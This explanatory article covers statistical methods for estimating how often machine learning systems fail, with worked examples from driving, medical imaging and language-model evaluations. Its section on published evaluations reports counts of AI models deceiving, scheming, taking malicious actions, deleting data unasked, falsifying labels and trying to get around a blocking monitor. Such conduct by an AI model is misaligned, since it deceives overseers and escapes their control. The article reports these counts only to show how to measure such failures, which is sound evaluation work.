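# Estimating how often machine learning systems fail by statistical sampling

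## What a failure rate is and what must be fixed before measuring it

The failure rate of a machine learning system is the probability that it fails on a case drawn from its actual use, or the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of use. People deciding whether to put such a system on a road or in a hospital need this number beforehand. They usually estimate it by statistical sampling. They run the system on a sample of cases, count the failures, and infer from the count how often it will fail on untested cases. Many of the methods come from software reliability engineering, where the required failure rates vary widely. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, listed targets of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for flight control in civil aircraft and $10^{-3}$ failures per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell nuclear reactor in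 Britain.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program meets its requirements, but they mostly cannot do this for large neural networks. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that formal methods do not scale to networks of that size, so verification depends on testing.

A conventional program that fails in certain circumstances will fail in them every time. Littlewood argues that its failures can still be given a probability because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. The randomness comes from the inputs, so a failure rate describes a system together with how people use it.

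### The statistical terms

A trial is one unit of use that either fails or does not, such as a self-driving car meeting a cyclist at a junction, or a chatbot giving one response to one prompt. The system under test is the learned system in one fixed version and configuration. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs or situations the system will meet. For a chatbot, it might specify that 12% of prompts are requests for help with code and 0.3% are questions about drug doses. In direct sampling, testers draw trials at random from the profile and count the failures.

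An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of the unknown rate from test results. The simplest divides the number of failures by the number of trials. In an example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), a self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios drawn from its operational profile, so the estimated near-miss rate is 17/500, or 3.4%.

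Another 500 scenarios would give a somewhat different count, and variance measures this scatter. For a simple proportion it is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the rate and $n$ the number of trials, which comes to 0.0000657 for the near misses. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.81 percentage points. Bias is the gap between the estimator's average over many repetitions and the true rate. If all 500 scenarios came from dry roads in daylight, but the car will also drive at night in the rain, the estimate would be biased. Adding more dry daylight scenarios would reduce the variance but not the bias.

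A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. The usual approximation takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If a chatbot gives 17 bad responses to 500 randomly drawn prompts, the estimated failure rate is 3.4% and the interval is 1.8% to 5.0%. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation, so a biased sample can produce a narrow interval around a wrong value. The approximation is also inaccurate when there are very few failures, as is usually the case in safety work.

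### Why finding failures does not give a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims of safety testing. Here $x$ is a sequence of events in the environment, $p(x)$ is its probability density, $f(x)$ is what then happens, and $\psi$ is the safety requirement. For example, $\psi$ could require that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

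- Falsification looks for any $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$, that is, any failure at all.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$.
- Failure probability estimation computes $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}]$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The total probability of failure can be far higher than the probability of the likeliest failure. Suppose the likeliest failing encounter has a probability of one in a million, and ten thousand other failing encounters have a probability of one in ten million each. The total is then about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times the probability of the likeliest encounter. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the total can also serve the other two aims, since the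 search finds failures and can rank them by likelihood. Pursuing those two aims does not, however, give the total probability. Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave, shifts the sample towards prompts that succeed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it shows where and how a model fails but does not give the probability of those failures under any independently chosen distribution of prompts.

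Counting bugs does not help either, because some bugs cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood cites a study by E. Adams of large IBM systems, which found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year" bugs, meaning that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. The systems held many thousands of these bugs and were still acceptably reliable. Fixing one bug that causes a failure once in 5 years on average lowers the failure rate by 0.2 failures a year, as much as fixing a thousand 5,000-year bugs. A team that has fixed 300 bugs cannot say how much it has lowered the failure rate until it knows how often each would have caused a failure in operation.

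Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish debug testing from operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. Debug testing is a deliberate search for defects, while in operational testing the tester runs the software on the same mix of inputs it will receive in use and waits for failures. Operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability and tends to find the frequent failures first. Debug testing may find more bugs for the same effort if the testers guess correctly where the bugs are, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate.

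The same split applies to testing self-driving cars. In mile-based testing, the car drives on roads or in simulation and encounters situations as they arise. Zhao and colleagues treat the miles as a random sequence of scenarios drawn from the operational profile. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage difficult situations. They divide the possible situations into "logical scenarios", such as a car cutting in on a motorway over a range of speeds and gaps, and run concrete cases with specific values from each. The industry prefers scenario-based testing because demonstrating safety by mileage alone would take millions or billions of miles. But a team that has covered every logical scenario still does not know the crash probability, because coverage does not measure how often each situation arises.

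Scenario-based testing also does not always produce the safer car after repairs. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model by Frankl and colleagues in which all failures lie in one region of situations and observing one failure leads to a complete fix. For example, the car might fail with probability 0.001 per random scenario, with a budget of 1,000 tests.

With random scenarios, the chance of missing the fault is $0.999^{1000}$, about 0.37, so the expected failure rate after testing is 0.00037. If the same tests are instead spread evenly over ten logical scenarios, only one of which contains the fault, that scenario gets a hundred tests. If it makes up 2% of real driving, 5% of the cases in it fail, so a hundred tests almost always catch the fault and the expected rate drops to about 0.000006. If it makes up half of real driving, only 0.2% of the cases in it fail, so a hundred tests usually miss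 the fault and the expected rate is 0.00082, more than double the rate with random scenarios. Which method does better therefore depends on the faulty scenario's share of real driving, which a list of the conditions in which the car may operate (its operational design domain) does not provide.

### The choices that define the quantity

Assessors have to settle what counts as a failure. For a car, it might be a death, a crash, a near miss, or a human taking the wheel. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, sort outcomes into severity levels and set a limit on events of *at least* each severity. If each limit counted only events of exactly that severity, a car at risk of failing for eroding its safety margins could pass by having a collision instead. For a chatbot, "harmful response" needs a written criterion and a judge, which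 is the person, program or model that decides whether a trial was a failure. Two laboratories with different criteria can correctly report different rates for the same model.

The unit of trial matters as much. If each chatbot response fails with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, a conversation of twenty responses contains at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. Independence is doubtful, though, since a model that has failed once in a conversation may well fail again in the same way. Zhao and colleagues accept scenarios, trips or whole missions as the unit, so long as the assessor can justify the statistical assumptions for that unit. If the outcomes of scenarios within a trip depend on one another, the trip is the safer choice.

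A system that acts only when called upon has a probability of failure per demand, while one that runs continuously has a failure rate per unit of exposure, such as an hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* illustrates the two with requirements for a reactor protection system, stated per demand, and for flight control, stated per hour. The standard model for separate trials is the Bernoulli process, in which every trial fails independently with the same probability $\theta$. The likelihood of a particular sequence of $t$ trials with $k$ failures is then $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{t-k}$. The standard model for continuous exposure is the Poisson process, in which failures arrive independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, so the expected number of failures over an exposure $T$ is $\lambda T$. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed 1. For example, a delivery robot may get stuck three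 times an hour. Both models assume that the probability or rate stays constant throughout the measurement, but a software update can change it.

Exposure, meaning how often a vehicle meets a given scenario, links the two. Myers and Saigol divide the tolerable rate of an event by the exposure to the scenario in which it might happen. If a regulator tolerates $10^{-7}$ serious crashes per hour from one type of scenario, and a typical vehicle meets that scenario once in 100 hours, at most $10^{-7}/0.01 = 10^{-5}$ of those encounters may end in a serious crash. If the vehicle met the scenario once an hour, the limit would be $10^{-7}$, a hundred times stricter.

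Then there is the operational profile itself. Once an assessor has fixed the profile and the other choices, the quantity has an exact definition. Zhao and colleagues write the probability of failure per random scenario as

$$\theta = \int_{x \in D} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx,$$

where $D$ is the space of all scenarios in which the car may operate, $I(x)$ equals 1 if scenario $x$ causes a failure and 0 if not, and $Op(x)$ is the density of $x$ under the operational profile. The integral adds up the probability of every scenario in which the car fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the corresponding quantity for classifiers, the probability of misclassification per random input.

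Changing $Op$ changes $\theta$ even when the system stays the same. Eshra and colleagues measured how often language models produce runaway long or repetitive output, using prompts generated artificially from the vocabulary of a second language model. Their estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, so they offer their figures as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as how often such output occurs in deployment.

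A real profile for a chatbot has to come from real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has a candidate model write a new one, and counts the undesired behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this was done with roughly 1.3 million conversations across four models of the GPT-5 series. The method still assumes that future users will resemble recent ones. Outside evaluators usually can't apply it to such conversations because, as OpenAI acknowledges, privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and judged it a useful starting point but no substitute for representative traffic.

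The last things to fix are the system's version and settings. For a chatbot, these include the model's weights, the operator's standing instructions, any tools and filters, and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the parts of an evaluation that behave like random draws, such as the test items and repeated runs, from fixed choices such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. Testers can average out the noise from random draws by gathering more data, but data gathered at one temperature doesn't reveal the failure rate at another. They should therefore report the setting and, if it is in doubt, the results under several.

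### Two sources of randomness in language models

Frankl and colleagues could assume that a repeated input always gives the same result. This doesn't hold for a language model at ordinary settings, which picks its response at random from many possible ones. Both the prompt and the response are therefore random. Evaluators call one such sampled response, or one run of an agent, a rollout.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a rollout on prompt $x$ is a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of these per-prompt probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt arrives:

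$$p = \sum_x Op(x)\,q(x).$$

This is the earlier integral with one alteration: the indicator, which had to be 0 or 1, has become a probability anywhere between them. The variance of a single trial splits accordingly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance due to the choice of question from the variance due to the model's varying answers to a fixed question. For outcomes that either fail or do not, the split is

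$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}[q(X)] + \mathbb{E}[q(X)(1-q(X))],$$

where $X$ is a prompt drawn at random from the profile.

Suppose two chatbots each have a failure rate of 1%. The first fails on 1% of rollouts for every prompt, while the second always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. The total variance is 0.0099 for both, but it comes entirely from sampling the response for the first chatbot and entirely from sampling the prompt for the second. Running twenty rollouts per prompt would therefore make the estimate more precise for the first chatbot but not for the second, which can only be measured more precisely with new prompts. One rollout on each of many independently drawn prompts gives an unbiased estimate of $p$ for both.

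Some evaluators try to remove the second source of randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, but this changes what they measure. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the measured risk for each prompt is then either 0 or 1, whatever $q(x)$ is at the settings users get. Wang notes that lowering the temperature changes the average score as well as the noise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance.

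Testing a single response per query can miss many failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Drawing 10,000 responses to each query instead of one increased the number of queries with at least one harmful response 6-fold to 60-fold, depending on the model. By this count, Llama-3.2-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 responses per query, but less safe beyond that.

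The number of prompts that produce at least one failure in $k$ rollouts depends on $k$, so it is not a failure rate. If a prompt fails with probability $q$ on each rollout, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-q)^k$. For $q = 0.001$, that is 0.1% with one rollout and 63% with a thousand. The count is useful for estimating what a persistent user could extract, while the average of $q$ across prompts, which is independent of $k$, can be used to predict how many failures a given volume of traffic will bring.

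### When the test set has the wrong mix

Test sets rarely match the operational profile. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then deployed at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Errors that were rare at the university hospital can become common elsewhere, even if the system doesn't change.

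Invented figures show how large the effect can be. We divide the images into three kinds, or strata, and assume that the classifier's failure rate within each stratum is the same at both hospitals.

| Kind of image | Failure rate | Share at university hospital | Share at rural hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | 80% | 40% |
| Patient with an implant | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Older portable scanner | 8% | 5% | 40% |
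| All images | | 1.1% fail | 3.8% fail |

The overall failure rates in the bottom row follow from the law of total probability, $\theta = \sum_i Op_i\,\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the failure rate in stratum $i$ and $Op_i$ is the stratum's share of operation. The university hospital's overall rate is 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.1%.

Now suppose the test set holds 1,000 images of each kind, and the classifier fails on 5, 20 and 80 of them. The raw failure rate is 105/3,000, or 3.5%, which is wrong for both hospitals. The assessor corrects it by reweighting, which multiplies each failure by its stratum's share in operation divided by that stratum's share in the test set. For the university hospital, the weights are 2.4, 0.45 and 0.15, so the failures count as 12 + 9 + 12 = 33, and the failure rate is 33/3,000, or 1.1%. For the rural hospital, the weights are 1.2, 0.6 and 1.2,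 which gives a rate of 3.8%.

The correction works only if the cases *within* each stratum are representative. If the rural hospital's portable scanners are older than those in the test set, 8% is the wrong figure, and changing the stratum's weight will not correct it. Myers and Saigol apply the same requirement to driving tests. Engineers may run any number of cases of a demanding scenario, but they must draw those cases in realistic proportions.

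Reweighting can also increase the variance of the estimate. A test set of 1,000 images in the university's proportions contains only 50 from portable scanners. Each of these needs a weight of 8 to match the rural hospital's proportions, so one failure more or fewer among them changes the estimate by 0.8 percentage points.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of input absent from the test set, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. If 3% of the patients are children and the test set has none, a measured failure rate of 1.1% on adults is compatible with an overall rate anywhere from about 1.07%, if the classifier never fails on children, to about 4.07%, if it always does. Even that range can be calculated only if someone knows about the missing 3%. According to the National Academies, many of the settings where people want to use machine learning are open worlds,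 in which a system will encounter new kinds of vehicle or new diseases even within its intended domain. Testers cannot measure the failure rate on a disease that nobody has seen yet, or know what share of patients will have it.

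## Counting failures in a random sample

Direct sampling needs no model of where the failures lie. The assessor works through six steps:

1. Fix the system's version and settings, the unit of trial, the definition of failure and the operational profile.
2. Set a target, meaning the highest tolerable failure rate, and a confidence level, usually 95%.
3. Calculate the number of trials, $n$, and decide how many failures the system may have and still pass.
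4. Draw $n$ trials at random from the profile, each independently of the others.
5. Run the trials, judge each one and count the failures, $k$.
6. Report $k$ and $n$ with a confidence interval or an upper confidence bound. At 95% confidence, such a bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions.

### When no trial fails

Suppose a pharmacy will accept a chatbot only if it gives dangerous answers to at most 1 in 1,000 questions, and the chatbot answers 3,000 random questions without giving one. The estimated rate is zero, but a chatbot with a small positive rate could easily have produced the same result.

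If the true rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Since $\ln 0.05 = -2.996$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the bound is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the pharmacy's 3,000 questions, the exact bound is 0.0998% and the rule gives 0.1%. With 20 trials, the figures are 13.9% and 15%, so the rule is slightly conservative. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For continuous exposure with failure rate $\lambda$, the probability of no failures in time $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the 95% bound on $\lambda$ is $2.996/T$.

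Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what kinds of system people submit for testing. For example, if 90 out of 100 chatbots fail at a rate of 0.12% and the other 10 at 0.01%, about 2.5 of the worse ones and 7.4 of the better ones would get through 3,000 questions without a failure. A quarter of the chatbots that pass would have a rate above the 0.1% bound.

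A bound also cannot show which of two systems fails less often when neither fails in the sample. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing, and tested whether the training made insecure code rarer. Two thousand rollouts from each of the original and trained models typically produced no failures, which limits both failure rates to at most 0.15%. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to show that the trained model failed less often.

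### When some trials fail

If the sample contains one or more failures, the assessor can report an interval around the estimate $\hat p = k/n$. Four methods are common. Each formula below gives a two-sided 95% interval, with $z = 1.96$.

The **normal approximation**, already used for the chatbot with 17 bad responses, is $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$.

The **Wilson interval** contains every candidate rate $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated at $p$ instead of $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

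$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have that probability. Software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution $\text{Beta}(k, n-k+1)$ and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of $\text{Beta}(k+1, n-k)$. For an upper bound alone, the assessor uses the 95% quantile of $\text{Beta}(k+1, n-k)$, which for $k=0$ is the zero-failure bound derived above.

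The **Jeffreys interval** is Bayesian, with a $\text{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ prior over the unknown rate. After $k$ failures in $n$ samples, the posterior is $\text{Beta}(k+\tfrac12, n-k+\tfrac12)$, and its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the limits of the interval. By convention, the lower limit is zero when there are no failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a count for which the methods give different intervals. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment and told it not to use the internet. In 2 of 500 samples, the model still took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects. The table compares the intervals for 2 failures in 500, for no failures in 500, and for the chatbot's 17 in 500.

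| Method | 0 in 500 | 2 in 500 | 17 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −0.15% to 0.95% | 1.8% to 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.76% | 0.11% to 1.45% | 2.1% to 5.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.74% | 0.05% to 1.44% | 2.0% to 5.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 0.50% | 0.08% to 1.28% | 2.1% to 5.3% |

The choice of interval hardly matters at 17 failures. At 2, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is about a third lower than Clopper–Pearson's. At 0, the normal interval has zero width. So does the bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the observed results, because resampling 500 successes always gives 500 successes.

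Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated evaluations. (The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, or CLT.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their nominal coverage even in small samples.

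The normal interval does much worse than that average when failures are rare. If a system fails on 0.1% of prompts, a test of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures. The interval then runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate, so its real coverage is about 39%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Their advice is sensible for describing a model's performance, where intervals that are too wide or too narrow are equally undesirable. In a safety claim, however, understating the failure rate is the dangerous error. With no failures in $n$ trials, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are about $3.00/n$ for Clopper–Pearson, $2.71/n$ for Wilson and $1.92/n$ for Jeffreys. A system whose true failure rate is $2/n$ has no failures in $n$ trials 13.5% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then too low, although a 95% bound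 should be too low only 5% of the time. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice for certifying that a rate is below a limit. When there are no failures, a uniform prior gives a bound of $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is nearly the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

### How many trials a target requires

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$, the assessor needs $n = \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ trials without a failure, or about $3/p$. Measuring a rate of $p$ with a standard error of 10% of the rate takes many more trials. The standard error divided by the rate is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, so the assessor needs $n = 100(1-p)/p$ trials, enough to produce about 100 failures.

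| Failure rate | Failure-free trials for a 95% bound | Trials for a standard error of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 999,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | about 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | about 1 billion |

A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% requires about 384 failures, and so nearly four times the trials in the last column. If a person takes a minute to judge each trial, establishing the bound at 1 in 10,000 takes about 500 hours. Reaching a 10% standard error at the same rate takes almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years.

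The zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. Suppose the target failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor runs 2,995 trials. A system with half the target rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. A longer test that allows a failure rejects far fewer of these better systems. With 4,742 trials and at most one failure, the 95% bound is still 1 in 1,000, and the system with a tenth of the target rate passes 92% of the time. With 6,294 trials and at most two failures, that system passes 97% of the time. The assessor has to choose the plan before the test begins.

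### Counts from published evaluations

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts as deceptive. The count was 180 out of 102,443, which is closer to 0.18%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.15% to 0.20%, so the sampling error is small. The monitor's mistakes could matter more, since it was 92% accurate on a small validation set. Because the prompts were synthetic, the figure isn't a rate for real ChatGPT conversations.

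Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and others in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. The 95% upper confidence bound on its misgrading rate is $1-0.05^{1/2800}$, or about 0.11%. A model that misgraded once in 1,000 rollouts on average would still show no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts about 6% of the time.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would comply with Auto-review, a second model that blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. Each rollout began just after Auto-review had blocked a command, and Astra failed if it retried a similar command or tried to get around the block. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never failed, but the system card's text does not give the number of rollouts, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The bound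 would be 1% with 300 rollouts and 0.01% with 30,000.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates of 0.00% for Astra and 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal circumvention benchmark", again without a sample size. If both models had the same number of rollouts and the figures are simple proportions, each had at least 339, because one failure in fewer would round to 0.30% or more. The upper bound on Astra's failure rate is then at most 0.88%, and possibly far lower.

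Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does give denominators. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and a monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, and severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and counted the runs in which Astra falsified data labels. In a control version, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause.

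| What the evaluators counted | Failures | Trials | Estimate | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview: responses flagged as deceptive | 180 | 102,443 | 0.18% | 0.15% to 0.20% |
| o4-mini, trained not to scheme: misgrading | 0 | 2,800 | 0 | at most 0.11% |
| Astra: flags at severity 3 or above | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Astra: flags at severity 4 | 0 | 54,218 | 0 | at most 0.0055% |
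| Astra: falsified labels | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Astra: falsified labels, harm explained | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | at most 0.015% |
| Astra: attempts to get around Auto-review | 0 | not stated | 0 | cannot be calculated |

GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above on the same coding tasks, which gives an interval of 0.106% to 0.169%. This does not overlap with Astra's interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. All these intervals assume independent trials and apply only to the situations tested. OpenAI warns that finding no failures when it tested whether Astra obeys restrictions does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction in other settings.

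### Fatal crashes and ultra-high reliability

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound gives

$$\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles without a death.}$$

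A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance without a death. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

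Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even if nobody had died in 20 million miles, the upper bound would have been 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. They also considered a target of $10^{-10}$ deaths per mile, which would take 30 billion miles without a death to demonstrate. The calculation assumes a constant risk per mile. Zhao and colleagues accepted this as a useful approximation for a finished design, but manufacturers normally update their cars during testing. Evidence from before the road tests can reduce the required mileage.

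In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered targets such as $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for flight control. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets that target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by writing several versions of a program separately and taking the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

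In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who starts with no preference among possible failure rates (a flat prior on $\lambda$) and then sees $T$ hours without a failure should assign probability $T/(T+t)$ to another $t$ hours without one. For $t=T$ this is one half, so a failure-free year gives only even odds of a second. An observer who wants 99% confidence that the next 10 hours will be failure-free must first see 990 hours without a failure. Both papers argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the required reliability, even if a program had it, so the confidence would have to come mostly from other evidence.

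These limits are less severe for a language model than for a car, because a laboratory can run many thousands of rollouts in parallel and grade them automatically. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million rollouts. But the rollouts must be independent draws from the operational profile, and more rollouts are much easier to produce than more independent prompts.

### Trials that are not independent

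A team that runs each of 1,000 prompts 10 times has 10,000 results, but if the model fails on a prompt once, it is likely to fail on it again. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. For rollouts on randomly drawn prompts, it is the share of the single-trial variance that comes from differences between prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[q(X)]}{p(1-p)}.$$

It runs from 0, when every prompt has the same failure rate, to 1, when each prompt fails always or never. With $J$ prompts and $m$ rollouts on each, the variance of the estimated rate is

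$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Jm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally precise. With 10 rollouts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 9\times0.5 = 5.5$, so the 10,000 trials are about as precise as 1,800 independent ones. More rollouts add little precision because the effective sample size approaches $J/\rho$ as $m$ grows. Even a million rollouts on each of these 1,000 prompts would be no more precise than 2,000 independent trials.

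If all 10,000 trials succeed, the data contain no information about $\rho$, because there are no failures that could cluster. Treating the trials as independent gives a bound of 0.03%, which may be far too low. A safe alternative is to count each prompt as one trial that fails if any of its 10 rollouts fails. With 1,000 such trials and no failures, the bound is 0.30%. This bound also holds for the failure rate per rollout, since a prompt is at least as likely to fail in 10 rollouts as in one.

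Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, samples the same prompts repeatedly and models every response as an independent trial, but acknowledges that correlation would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Independence is usually a reasonable assumption for a single prompt, because each response is a fresh draw. It becomes a problem when an evaluator combines results from several prompts and applies them to new ones. The Apollo figures above have the same limitation. Ten thousand runs of one simulated task give a precise failure rate for that task, but they count as only one observation when estimating the rate across other tasks.

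Results on different prompts can be correlated too, if the prompts come from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the resulting loss of precision on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by changing details in templates. A small mathematics model answered tests of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score between tests was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals calculated by assuming independence were about equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

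The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.66. The standard deviation should therefore rise by a factor of √7.66, or 2.77, but it rose by a factor of 3.52 on the data Qiu held back for checking. The simple formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template tests used a large share of those available, which made their scores unusually stable. Correcting the formula for this gives a predicted factor of 3.49.

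On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, results on tasks from the same project typically had a correlation of only about 0.03. But 40 tasks from two projects estimated the failure rate about as precisely as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

Qiu also compared two corrections. The first estimates $\rho$ from a pilot study or from earlier systems' results and widens the usual interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%, but when the score was the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, coverage with 10 templates was only 76%. The second correction resamples whole templates or projects from the test itself. Its coverage was 85% with 10 templates and 0% with a single project, because one project contains no information about how projects differ.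 Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that standard errors adjusted for clusters were too small in small samples, while a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage.

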